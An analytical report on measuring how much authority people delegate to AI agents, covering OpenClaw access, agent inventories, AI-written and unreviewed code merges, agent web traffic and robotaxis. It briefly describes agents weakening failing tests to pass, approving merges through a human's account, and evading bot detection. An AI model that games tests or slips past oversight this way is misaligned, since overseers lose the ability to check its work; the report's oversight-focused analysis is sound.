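An OpenClaw installation's authority depends on its owner's choices. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* notes that users often give it extensive access to their files and command line, and sometimes full administrative control of the computer. OpenClaw stores credentials as unencrypted text, according to Token Security, so any other program running under the same user account can read them.

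Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises organisations testing OpenClaw to use a separate or virtual machine, dedicated credentials with few privileges, and only non-sensitive data. A count of users doesn't distinguish an employee who follows that advice from one who installs OpenClaw on a work laptop with full access to email. A measure of authority would have to record the accounts and privileges each installation has.

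Oso's chief executive cites a scan that found over 40,000 OpenClaw instances exposed online. Cyera writes that over 40,000 agent instances were "running malicious community-contributed integrations", which is a much more serious claim. If both refer to the same scan, one of them has misdescribed it. Either way, the number includes hobbyists' computers and doesn't show how many agents can reach company systems.

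### What a company inventory would record

SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 53 per cent of organisations in EMA's survey had an automated, central inventory of their agents, 18 per cent kept one by hand and 28 per cent had only partial visibility. A list of agents' names would show little about what they are allowed to do. Cequence's security chief, Randolph Barr, told Alger that companies should ask whether each agent does what they intended, and whether it has its own access or inherited its creator's.

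The table shows what a fuller entry might contain if Oso's sales manager had connected an agent to the customer database.

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | Sales operations manager; updates closing dates |
| Identity and credential | Manager's login, through a token with no expiry date |
| Location | Manager's work laptop |
| Access | All 500 sales opportunities |
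| Privileges granted | View, edit, delete, export, share, reassign territories, create reports, delete reports |
| Privileges used in the past 90 days | View and edit |
| Autonomy | Edits and deletes without approval; asks before exporting |
| Power to extend its access | Cannot create accounts or keys |
| Approval by the company | None; IT found it by reviewing tokens |
| Records and shut-off | Log shows the manager's name; IT can revoke the token |
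| Retirement date | Not set |

Recording both the privileges an agent has been granted and the ones it uses would show which privileges the company could remove. If an agent can delete customer records but never does, the company could revoke that right without interrupting the agent's work. The company could also count how many of its agents can delete customer records unsupervised, and check whether that number is rising.

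The retirement date would help with agents that people have stopped using. EMA found that 31 per cent of pilot projects had been paused indefinitely or abandoned, and Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that many left working credentials behind. In the CSA survey that Token Security funded, only 21 per cent of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

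A good inventory would also mark missing details as unknown and estimate how many agents it leaves out. Suppose a scan of work computers finds 60 agents and a review of account tokens finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The company has found 80 agents. The token review found half of the agents in the scan, so it may have found about half of all the agents. That would make the total about 100, including 20 that neither search found. This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent. But both could miss an agent on a home computer that uses a copied browser login, so the true number may be higher.

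## The share of software written and merged by AI agents

Programmers record nearly every change to their software, including which account made it, which account approved it and when it took effect. Many of these records are public, so outsiders can see some of what agents do with their access. Claims that AI writes some percentage of the world's code rely on the same records, but the percentages often measure different things.

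### From a line of code to a release

Suppose an agent has to fix a date error on a shop's website. It edits the code on a branch, a separate copy that customers don't use, and saves the edits as a commit, a labelled set of changes. It then opens a pull request, a request to add the commit to the main version. Automated tests run, and a person or another program may review the change. A person or program then merges it into the main version, and the shop later releases the new version to customers.

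| Step | Authority the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Write and commit | Permission to change files on a branch |
| Open a pull request | An account, its own or a person's, that can propose changes |
| Review | Permission to comment, or to give an approval that counts under the project's rules |
| Merge | Permission to change the main version, subject to those rules |
| Release | Permission to publish, or to merge into a version that goes live automatically |

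An agent that can only open pull requests may waste reviewers' time, but it can't change the main version. Projects draw the line in different places. In dotnet/runtime, one of its open-source projects, Microsoft doesn't let GitHub's Copilot agent open pull requests on its own. GitHub's AI reviewer, on the other hand, can now give approvals that count towards the number a project requires, according to Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*

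"AI code" can mean several things. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer decides whether to keep it. A model can also write whole files that a person then submits. An agent can submit the change itself, and it can be merged without human review. How often agents submit changes and how often changes are merged without review are the most informative measures of delegated authority, but many published percentages cover only how much of the code AI wrote.

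### How researchers detect agents

To find software built with AI help, researchers can look for co-author lines and settings files, as Merlin Stein did for MCP servers. Files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which hold instructions for agents, are another sign. Some agents have their own accounts, so anyone can look up their public work. Some use recognisable branch names, such as those starting with `codex/`.

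The search method affects which agents a study finds and how much of their work it counts. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several methods to search more than 180 million repositories. In data up to late 2025, it found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but a search for Claude Code's account alone found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3 per cent. Codex opened more pull requests than any other agent compared but hardly appeared in commits, while Claude Code was prominent in commits and nearly absent from pull requests.

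Any of the marks that identify an agent's work can be missing. Users can switch off Claude Code's co-author line, and a "squash merge", which combines several commits into one, can remove it. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found that 7.4 per cent of instruction files with rules on commit messages prohibit crediting AI, while 3.5 per cent require it. Amplifying, a company that tracks 34 coding agents, reports in its *Methodology* that it finds no public mark for 12 of them.

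One company's records show that a search for agents' marks can miss most of the pull requests agents worked on. Manji studied 723 pull requests at a fintech startup, excluding routine updates by dependency bots. Only 229 (32 per cent) carried an agent's mark. Manji attributed another 428 to agents because they came from the technical lead's account, which agents mostly operated. Saved sessions confirmed that agents were involved in 330 of the 342 that could be checked. Together, the marked and attributed pull requests make up about 91 per cent of the total, nearly three times the marked share. Few companies rely on agents this heavily, so the gap may usually be smaller.

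False detections seem rarer than missed ones. Amplifying cites manual checks in which 0.25 to 2 per cent of detections were false. But a co-author line doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python from the code alone, and estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. This method can find AI-written code that isn't marked as such, but it can't distinguish functions an agent submitted from those a person accepted from autocomplete.

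### One hundred changes, three shares

Suppose a company merges 100 pull requests across ten projects. Agents wrote 30 of them, averaging 350 lines each, and people wrote the other 70, averaging 100 lines each. Eight of the projects received at least one change from an agent.

| Unit | Calculation | "AI share" |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 10,500 of 17,500 | 60% |
| Pull requests | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Projects with any agent change | 8 of 10 | 80% |

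The share by line is easy to inflate. If an agent also reformatted a file of 10,000 lines, the share would rise to about 75 per cent without any change in how the software works. The share by project does not reflect how much agents do, because one change counts as much as 50. Outsiders can also miss agents' work. If half of the agents' pull requests carried no mark, an outsider would put their share at 15 per cent instead of 30.

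The share of agent changes merged without human review depends on the denominator. If agents wrote 30 of 100 merged pull requests, and 12 of those 30 had no human review, the unreviewed agent changes would make up 40 per cent of the agents' changes but 12 per cent of all changes.

### Projects with traces of agents

For *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched about 128,000 GitHub projects for agents' files, commits and pull requests. They have repeated the search several times, so different figures circulate under the same title.

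| Date of data | Share of projects with agent traces |
|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 15.9–22.6% |
| 21 February 2026 | 22.2–28.7% |
| Early April 2026 | 26.5–32.9% |
| End of May 2026 | 31.6–38.2% |

Robbes and colleagues published the October range as their original estimate. The lower figure in each row counts only projects in which they found a trace of agent use, and the higher one adds an estimate of the projects they missed. In April, for example, about 65 per cent of the projects with agent files also had detectable agent commits. The higher estimate assumes that agent commits were detectable in the same proportion of agent-using projects without such files.

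The lower figure doubled in seven months, but it is partly cumulative. A project with a single agent commit from 2025 still counts, even if nobody there has used an agent since.

The April figures come from a companion paper, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), in which the same team also examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025. Between 71.8 and 76.2 per cent of these had traces of agent use. Among projects with both agent files and agent commits, 52 per cent of the newer ones showed agent involvement in over a fifth of their commits, compared with 26 per cent of the older ones. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, and developers of such tools are unusually likely to use agents.

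Zarzycki's count from October 2026 looks lower, at 26.3 per cent of 22,854 popular and active projects. But Zarzycki looked only for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in each project's top folder, so the count excludes projects whose agents leave only other traces.

### Amplifying's changing figures

Amplifying samples the newest pull requests on public GitHub to measure current activity. The December edition of its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that 17.8 per cent of 1,990 pull requests carried an agent's mark, and nearly all of those marks were Claude Code's. The November edition reported 21 per cent of 1,805, and Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) gives 21 per cent of 600 for August.

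The apparent fall in December is weak evidence that agents are doing less. Amplifying's totals imply about 11 million new public pull requests a week, so a sample of 2,000 covers roughly two minutes. Daily figures for Claude Code alone cover far more activity, and they also fell, from the 19.8 per cent that Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) reports for 31 October to 17.5 per cent on 30 November. But 30 November was a Monday and 31 October was a Saturday, when people probably open fewer pull requests while Claude Code opens about as many as usual, which would raise its share.

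Both editions give a much higher figure, 30.1 per cent, for pull requests in 32 programming languages throughout October. This figure relies on estimated counts, which Amplifying warns can vary by 30 to 40 per cent between measurements. Variation of that size would account for almost all of the difference from the sample's 21 per cent. The sample contains exact counts, so about a fifth is the safer figure for marked pull requests on public GitHub. Agents presumably open a larger share than that.

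Two other changes look like detection failures. Between the November and December editions, weekly pull requests from Google's agent Jules fell from 23,134 to 9, and those from the Copilot agent fell from 12,025 to 170. Amplifying describes Copilot's decline as real because its count of the bot account's pull requests is exact. But even an exact count misses pull requests made under a different account or label, and two companies' products are unlikely to have lost almost all their users in the same month.

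### What companies report

DX, which measures programmers' productivity for employers, asks developers how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. The average answer was 27.4 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22 per cent a quarter earlier, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026), whose title rounds the figure up. The survey covers private code at more than 500 organisations, which public data can't cover, but it relies on developers' memories. It also averages their answers, apparently without weighting them by how much code each person merged.

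Jellyfish's *AI Engineering Trends* for August 2026 uses records from 1,300 companies. It reports that agents accounted for 48 per cent of pull requests at "top adopters", which is a poor guide to the share at a typical customer. Jellyfish attributes a pull request to agents if an agent's account opened it or made any commit in it. The count can therefore include changes that a person mostly wrote, and it may miss work that an agent did entirely through a person's account.

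AI companies' statements about their own code are harder to use. Anthropic reports merging over 30,000 changes a day, according to Manji, but that number doesn't show what share agents wrote or how many changes a person reviewed. Microsoft does report a share for dotnet/runtime, where the Copilot agent produced 878 (22.2 per cent) of the 3,960 pull requests that came from Microsoft or the agent. Microsoft says this overstates the agent's share of the effort because the agent's changes tend to be narrower than people's.

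### Merging without a human reviewer

Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) examined merged agent pull requests in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. Of 268 merged between 16 July and 14 August, 54.5 per cent had no human reviewer. The share was 44.3 per cent of 230 in an earlier capture for May and June, and 56 per cent of 268 in the November and December editions, which both cover 30 July to 28 August. The latest edition therefore uses summer data, and its period overlaps by about two weeks with the one that produced 54.5 per cent. Both editions also state that most merged agent work "still passes a human", which contradicts their own finding that 44 per cent had a human reviewer.

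The rise since May is only slightly larger than chance could produce in samples of this size. The mix of agents also changed. ZCode, a newly listed agent, had no human reviewer on 87 per cent of its merged changes, while Claude Code's unreviewed share fell from 67 to 56 per cent. Amplifying samples about 120 pull requests from each agent, regardless of how many the agent opens, so its total gives agents roughly equal weight and doesn't describe a typical agent pull request.

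Amplifying counts a review as human only if it comes from a person other than the author. If a programmer reads every line that Claude Code wrote and merges the change from their own account, the change counts as unreviewed. A change can also be counted as human-reviewed when no person reviewed it. At the startup that Manji studied, all 263 merges into the main version from 3 October onwards had an approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only approval, through the technical lead's account. The records can't show whether the lead had made the decision or left it to the agent.

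Jellyfish's figure is far lower. At the median company, only 0.7 per cent of merged pull requests had AI tools as their sole reviewers, and at the leading adopters the figure was 3.5 per cent or more. Jellyfish divides by all merged pull requests, including those people wrote, while Amplifying divides by agents' pull requests alone. Amplifying's figure also includes pull requests that received no review, which Jellyfish's definition seems to leave out. Companies that pay to monitor their programmers may also require review more often than public projects do.

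### Lost oversight or routine work

Projects often merge people's code without review too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that projects merged on average 34.5 per cent of agents' pull requests and 30.5 per cent of people's with no human review. Some maintainers are stricter with agents. In the five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined, maintainers merged 12 per cent of the agent pull requests that no third party had approved, and 61 per cent of such pull requests from people. Nearly all the agent pull requests came from one product, Devin, so the rate may differ for other agents.

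These comparisons support the reassuring explanation that people skip review when a change is small and automated tests can catch the likely mistakes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 288 of 364 merged agent pull requests had no recorded round of feedback and no edits by reviewers. That would happen if the changes were good and simple, but also if nobody read them.

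The evidence on tests is limited. In Amplifying's summer data, 62.5 per cent of Codex's merged pull requests and 47.5 per cent of Claude Code's changed a test file, but this doesn't show that the tests passed or were any good. An agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it. In Zarzycki's data, 4.9 per cent of the instruction files with rules on writing tests explicitly forbid this.

Equal review rates can also hide a loss of oversight, because a person who merges their own change without review has at least thought about the code, while no person has thought about an agent's change that nobody reads. Other agents now do much of the checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among pull requests with any recorded review, 57.6 per cent of those by agents were reviewed only by agents, compared with 52.9 per cent of those by people. Maintainers may also read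 changes without leaving a comment.

Neither explanation is likely to fit every project. An unreviewed change to a widely used security library could matter far more than one to a hobby project with ten stars, but Amplifying's total counts them equally. A better measure would cover only changes that went live without human review, and record whether they had passed the required tests and how often someone later had to undo them.

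### How much of the extra code reaches users

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted AI tools. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Supervised agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents take a task and return a pull request.

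| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

According to the study's summary, a cumulative increase of 180 per cent in commits shrinks to 30 per cent in releases. The 180 per cent includes the effect of autonomous agents, but the 30 per cent can't, because Demirer and colleagues didn't estimate their effect on releases, reasoning that these agents can't release software directly. But whether an agent can do so depends on its permissions. At Manji's startup, anything added to the production branch went live automatically, so an agent allowed to merge there could have released software.

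The increases are averages of each developer's percentage change, so people who previously did little have a large effect on them. Among the least active quarter of developers, supervised agents raised commits by 217 per cent, compared with 62 per cent among the most active. The estimated increase in releases varies by product, from 29 per cent for Claude Code users to almost nothing for the other two. Some of the effect may come from people adopting a tool just as they start a busy period. When Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, they found a 23 per cent rise in commits, although Docker may itself make programmers more productive.

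App stores show a similar gap between supply and use. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four stores studied.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each step combines the previous step's output with human work, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. In the model, unlimited code would multiply the next step's output by at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution and θ is the percentage by which the next step's output rises when the supply of code rises by 1 per cent. If θ were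 0.5, the maximum gain would be 26 per cent.

That ceiling exists because people still have to do part of the work. Better models could raise it by producing code that needs less checking, but a company can also raise it by changing a setting so that agents' work no longer needs human approval. Eastwood's article about the study for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, advises leaders to consider using AI to reduce "the red tape associated with approvals". Companies that want more releases have a reason to let agents merge their own work, even if the agents have not become more reliable.

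## Automated and agent traffic on the web

Software projects record which account made each change, but most websites let anyone read their pages without an account. The best outside evidence about agents on the web comes from companies that carry or screen traffic for many sites. Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs, these companies' counts cover agents from many developers. But the companies mostly count page requests, and an agent needs almost no privileges to read a public page.

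### What a page request reveals

When someone asks an agent to find a flight, the agent might open an airline's website. If the airline uses Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for more than 20 per cent of the web, the request reaches Cloudflare first. Cloudflare can see the page requested, the internet address the request came from and the "user agent", a much older term than "AI agent" for the line of text in which the visiting software identifies itself. It can't see what the person asked the agent to do, or whether a person was involved at all.

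| Visitor | Example | What usually identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Someone comparing fares in Chrome | Ordinary browser, irregular mouse movements |
| Ordinary bot | Program that checks whether the site is working | Its name, or simple repeated requests |
| Training crawler | OpenAI's GPTBot, collecting text to train models | Its name and published internet addresses |
| Search crawler | OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, building a search index | Its name and published internet addresses |
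| Fetch for a user | ChatGPT-User, opening a page to answer a question | Its name and published internet addresses |
| Agent that clicks, logs in or buys | Claude operating Chrome | A signature if it has one, otherwise its behaviour |

Bots can easily give websites a false name. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that many requests using the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from the companies that run those bots. With Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare's *The age of agents* promotes, the operator signs part of each request with a secret key and the website checks the signature, which is harder to fake than a name. A valid signature shows who runs the software, but not what its user has allowed it to do.

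*Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, explains how Cloudflare began sorting bots by behaviour in July 2026. The "Agent" class covers bots that act for a person, usually in real time. It includes both ChatGPT-User, which only fetches pages, and agents that operate a browser. A separate "Transact" class covers checkout actions, and one bot can belong to several classes. The Transact class is more useful for measuring authority because the Agent class mixes bots that only read pages with bots that take actions.

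One company's software can also act for thousands of customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) warns that websites see these intermediaries instead of the users behind them. A website could therefore record agents sent by 10,000 people as one well-known visitor. Lee and Becker propose adding a line to each request to name the operator behind the intermediary, but this would not identify the individual user.

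### Agents in a user's own browser

Some agents work inside the browser on a person's computer. Their requests come from a home internet connection, with the same user-agent string as any other copy of Chrome. If the person is already logged in to an airline's site, the agent may not need to log in.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested how well websites could identify AI agents. They built a site with pages for booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum, and ran seven agents through these tasks about 1,000 times each. The agents included ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. Cloudflare's bot detection identified only one of the seven agents.

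However, the agents behaved differently from people. Some pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on such behaviors and on details of the browser, and it detected all seven agents. But they trained and tested it on the same agents, so the result doesn't show that it would detect others. A developer could also make an agent move the mouse more like a person.

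Cloudflare has since launched its own behavioural detector, Precursor. It tracks pointer movements, typing rhythm and changes of focus throughout a visit, because modern bots can pass a single check (Elmore and Wolters, *Introducing Precursor*). Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report 206 million Precursor evaluations across 73,438 sites in 24 hours. They found that control often passes from a person to an agent and back during one visit, so labelling the whole visit "human" or "agent" would be wrong. For example, a shopper may choose the goods and have an assistant handle the checkout.

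Cloudflare classifies requests as definitely automated if they match known signs of a bot, and as likely automated if a model predicts that they are. Its count of human requests includes those from any agents it misses.

### Why 57.5 per cent is not the agents' share

In June 2026, Cloudflare's public dashboard attributed 57.5 per cent of requests to bots and 42.5 per cent to people. "Bots" includes search crawlers, price scrapers, programs that check whether sites are working, and attackers' scripts, as well as AI agents. HotHardware nevertheless reported that AI agents had overtaken humans as the internet's primary users. Cloudflare has encouraged this reading. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, attributed the bots' lead to the growth of agent traffic, and *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) uses "agent traffic" for everything that isn't human.

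It is unclear whether the crossover was new. HotHardware describes the figure as a share of HTTP requests, which can include every image and script on a page, whereas the *Cloudflare Radar Special Report* places the crossover in requests for HTML, the main file of each page. A person's visit can trigger dozens of image requests, while a crawler may request only the HTML, so bots tend to make up a larger share of HTML requests than of all HTTP requests.

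If the June 2026 figure is for page requests, bots were making more of them than people long before then. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson) reports that non-AI bots made half of all page requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people did. That puts people's share at about 43 per cent, almost the same as in June 2026. In early June 2025 the gap reached 25 points, which means people made at most 37.5 per cent of page requests. Prince conceded that the data on the date of the crossover were "a bit messy", according to Tom's Hardware.

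Little of the crawling in Cloudflare's breakdown by purpose is clearly for a user. In June 2026, 51.8 per cent of requests from crawlers with an identified purpose were for training, 36.6 per cent were for mixed uses and 8.6 per cent were for search, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*. The remaining 3 per cent included requests for pages to answer users' questions. Some agent activity may also fall under mixed uses. These percentages can't be applied to the 57.5 per cent, because many bots in that total aren't crawlers of this kind.

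Belson found that AI bots made an average of 4.2 per cent of page requests in 2025, ranging from 2.4 to 6.4 per cent. Google's main crawler, which serves both search and AI training, made another 4.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues' figure of 8.7 per cent for AI bots equals the sum of these two shares. Most AI bot requests were for training. Requests made to answer users' questions grew more than 15-fold during the year, but training crawlers made up to 32 times as many.

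The share of websites that receive AI bot traffic is easily confused with AI bots' share of all web traffic. Wang and colleagues first give 38.7 per cent as the share of the top million websites that received any AI bot traffic in 2024, but a page later they misstate it as AI bots' share of all web traffic.

Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (end of September 2026) still puts automated traffic at more than half of the total and calls agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic. HUMAN Security's data show that agent traffic can grow very fast and remain tiny.

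### Growth from a small base

HUMAN Security sells protection against bots and has around 1,200 customers, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. It reports that agent traffic grew by 7,851 per cent in 2025, or about 80-fold, but acknowledges that agent traffic in 2024 was very low. In December 2025, agents still accounted for only 1.7 per cent of AI-driven traffic. Their share for the whole year was about 0.6 per cent, with training crawlers and scrapers making up the rest.

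Comet and ChatGPT Agent account for about 0.6 per cent in HUMAN Security's breakdown by user agent. The company seems to have identified hardly any other products, although its definition also covers ChatGPT Atlas and OpenClaw. The growth rate may therefore depend heavily on when a few recognisable products launched.

| Company | Figure | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 57.5% automated, June 2026 | Requests to sites on its network |
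| Cloudflare | 4.2% from AI bots, 2025 average | HTML page requests |
| HUMAN Security | 7,851% growth in agent traffic, 2025 | Its own, very low count for 2024 |
| HUMAN Security | 1.7% from agents, December 2025 | AI-driven traffic on its customers' sites |
| Imperva | 53% automated, 2025 | All traffic it observed |
| Akamai | More than 300% growth in AI bot traffic | AI bot traffic when it began tracking |

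Imperva, a security company owned by Thales, classed 40 per cent of the traffic it observed as malicious bots and 13 per cent as other automation, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. A bot that breaks into an account with a stolen password has the owner's privileges, but nobody delegated them, so most of this automated traffic is not evidence of delegated authority. Shadow AI Watch notes that the recommendations in Imperva's report point towards products Thales sells.

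Akamai (2026), another network company, found that training crawlers accounted for the largest share of AI bot activity. By its figures, AI bot traffic more than quadrupled, but that growth rate doesn't show how much of the traffic on its network came from AI bots, let alone from agents.

If agents made 1.7 per cent of AI bot requests, and AI bots made 4.2 per cent of all requests, identified agents would account for about 0.07 per cent of traffic. The share could be much larger only if the companies had missed many agents. Fortune (2026) nevertheless implies that agents caused Cloudflare's crossover by presenting it alongside HUMAN Security's growth rate.

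### From a million requests to 23 changes

The table starts with a million page requests and narrows them to those in which an agent changes something, such as submitting a form or placing an order. It is only an illustration, because it combines figures from different companies, dates and kinds of request. The last rate is an assumption.

| Step | Rate | Requests left |
|---|---|---|
| All page requests | | 1,000,000 |
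| Automated | 57.5% of all requests (Cloudflare, June 2026) | 575,000 |
| AI bots | 4.2% of all requests (Cloudflare, 2025) | 42,000 |
| Agents | 1.7% of AI bot requests (HUMAN Security, December 2025) | 714 |
| On account, login or checkout pages | 16.1% of agents' requests (HUMAN Security, 2025) | 115 |
| Change something | One in five (assumed) | 23 |

This would be 23 in a million, or one for every 25,000 automated requests. The result is very sensitive to missed agents. If 1 per cent of the 425,000 requests attributed to people came from agents in users' browsers, there would be 4,250 more agent requests and, at the same rates, the number of changes would rise from 23 to about 160. A small error in the "human" category therefore affects estimates of what agents do far more than whether bots make 55 or 60 per cent of requests.

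HUMAN Security's breakdown of agent activity by page is also weaker evidence of purchases than it seems. Product and search pages accounted for 77 per cent of the activity, and checkout pages for only 2.3 per cent. HUMAN Security interprets the checkout activity as agents making purchases without direct human involvement. But an agent can open a checkout page to find the delivery cost and then leave, and many payment schemes require the buyer to approve the purchase.

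Page counts can miss changes too. Many websites send a completed form as a background request instead of loading a new page. An agent that books a flight through an MCP server may never open the airline's website.

### What traffic shows about authority

Traffic data can show agents becoming active on more sites and in more industries. In HUMAN Security's data, 46.6 per cent of agent traffic was in retail, 28.5 per cent in streaming and media, and 19.2 per cent in travel. But these shares partly reflect which companies buy HUMAN Security's services.

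Request volume is a poor measure of how much authority people have delegated to agents. An agent that checks a public fare once a minute makes 1,440 requests a day with no more access than any visitor to the site, while one that logs in to a bank once a month to pay the rent makes only a handful of requests but has far more authority. *Building an open Agentic Internet* reports that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that haven't changed since their last visit. If developers fixed this, traffic would fall but agents' permissions would stay the same.

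Website owners' choices also affect the counts. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare would block training and agent bots by default on pages with ads, for sites new to its network. Cloudflare says site owners can also set rules for individual personal agents. Developers whose agents get blocked have a reason to stop declaring them, which would make agent traffic appear to fall even if it had not.

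Counting authenticated sessions, in which an agent works inside a logged-in account, would be more informative than counting requests for public pages, because it would show that agents had access to something private. Counting the number of different accounts would be better still, because one agent may log in 50 times a day. HUMAN Security's figure of 5 per cent for login pages can't replace either count, because it can include failed attempts and misses agents that start in a browser where the user is already logged in.

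Websites could also count completed transactions, such as orders, cancellations and password changes, and record whether a person confirmed the last step. Suppose a shop takes 10,000 orders in a week. Agents fill the basket for 500 of them and place 100 of those without asking for confirmation. Agents therefore helped with 5 per cent of orders but had the authority to complete 1 per cent on their own. The shop knows which orders went through, and a company such as Cloudflare may know which visits involved an agent, so they would have to combine their records to calculate either figure.

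## AI control of vehicles, robots and industrial equipment

An agent that merges code or places an order changes a record, and people or other machines do any physical work that follows. Other AI systems control machines through actuators, which are parts such as motors, brakes and valves that turn signals into physical effects. Ordinary cars and lifts also have actuators, so a count of AI authority should include only machines whose actuators an AI system directs.

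### A counting rule

A machine belongs in a count of AI-controlled machines if a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote, chooses its actions. Its autonomy can be measured by whether a person can intervene in time to prevent harm. The greatest force, speed or area involved gives a rough idea of the damage it could do.

| Machine | Does a learned model choose the action? | Can a person intervene in time? | Greatest force, speed or area |
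|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm that welds the same seam all day | No, it repeats a fixed program | Rarely, so a fence keeps people away | High force, within the arm's reach |
| Robotaxi | Yes | Rarely in a sudden emergency | A car's weight at freeway speed, across a city |
| Driver-assistance system | Usually, for steering and speed | Yes, if the driver is watching | A car's weight at freeway speed |
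| AI-controlled cooling plant | Yes, if a model sets the pumps and valves | Usually, because temperatures change slowly | One building and everything in it that needs cooling |

Under this rule, the welding arm doesn't count, however strong it is. The robotaxi counts as unsupervised and the driver-assistance system as supervised. The cooling plant counts only if the model's settings take effect directly, because an engineer who reads the model's suggestions and enters them by hand still controls the plant.

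How much time a person has to intervene depends on the machine. In October 2021, a test car from the robotaxi company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a tiny rounding error had shut down the driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A remote operator would have had to notice the fault, understand the scene and steer in that time. By contrast, an engineer might have several minutes to correct a bad setting in a cooling plant.

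California already bases its testing requirements for driverless vehicles on weight and speed. Under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised in April 2026, a company must drive 10,000 test miles with a person on board before it can test a low-speed vehicle without one. The requirement is 50,000 miles for an ordinary car and 500,000 for a vehicle over 10,000 pounds. Heavy vehicles then need another 500,000 driverless miles before the company can put them into service.

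### Robotaxis

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo doesn't publish exact numbers for each city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates that add up to more than 3,600 cars, including over 1,200 in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles. Neither source covers China, where Pony.ai now operates.

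Public filings are a poor substitute for a company's own count of its robotaxis. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services, doesn't publish a list of active vehicles. Platform Aeronaut's *California CPUC AV Reporting* (2026) searched the filings for vehicle identifiers and found 134, from four of the six operators. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles alone.

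Mileage comes closer to measuring unsupervised work. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre y ahora prepara* (2026). If its cars average 20 miles an hour, that is 2.5 million hours a quarter, equivalent to about 1,100 cars driving day and night.

Counting rides instead of miles would give a different picture. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from CPUC data that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 18 per cent more than in the second, while rides fell by 3 per cent to 4.08 million. Cars had no passenger for 47.9 per cent of the miles, but a car without passengers can hit a cyclist just as easily.

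Fleet size also doesn't reflect changes in what the cars are allowed to do. Waymo's fleet continued to grow during the more than two months, until the end of July, when the company kept its cars off freeways, which lowered their top speed. In August the CPUC approved a larger service area, and the next filing listed 18 counties instead of five. Hubbard calls this "a statement of intent more than a measure of growth", because the public data don't show where rides took place. The approval still matters as a measure of authority, even before the cars arrive in the new area.

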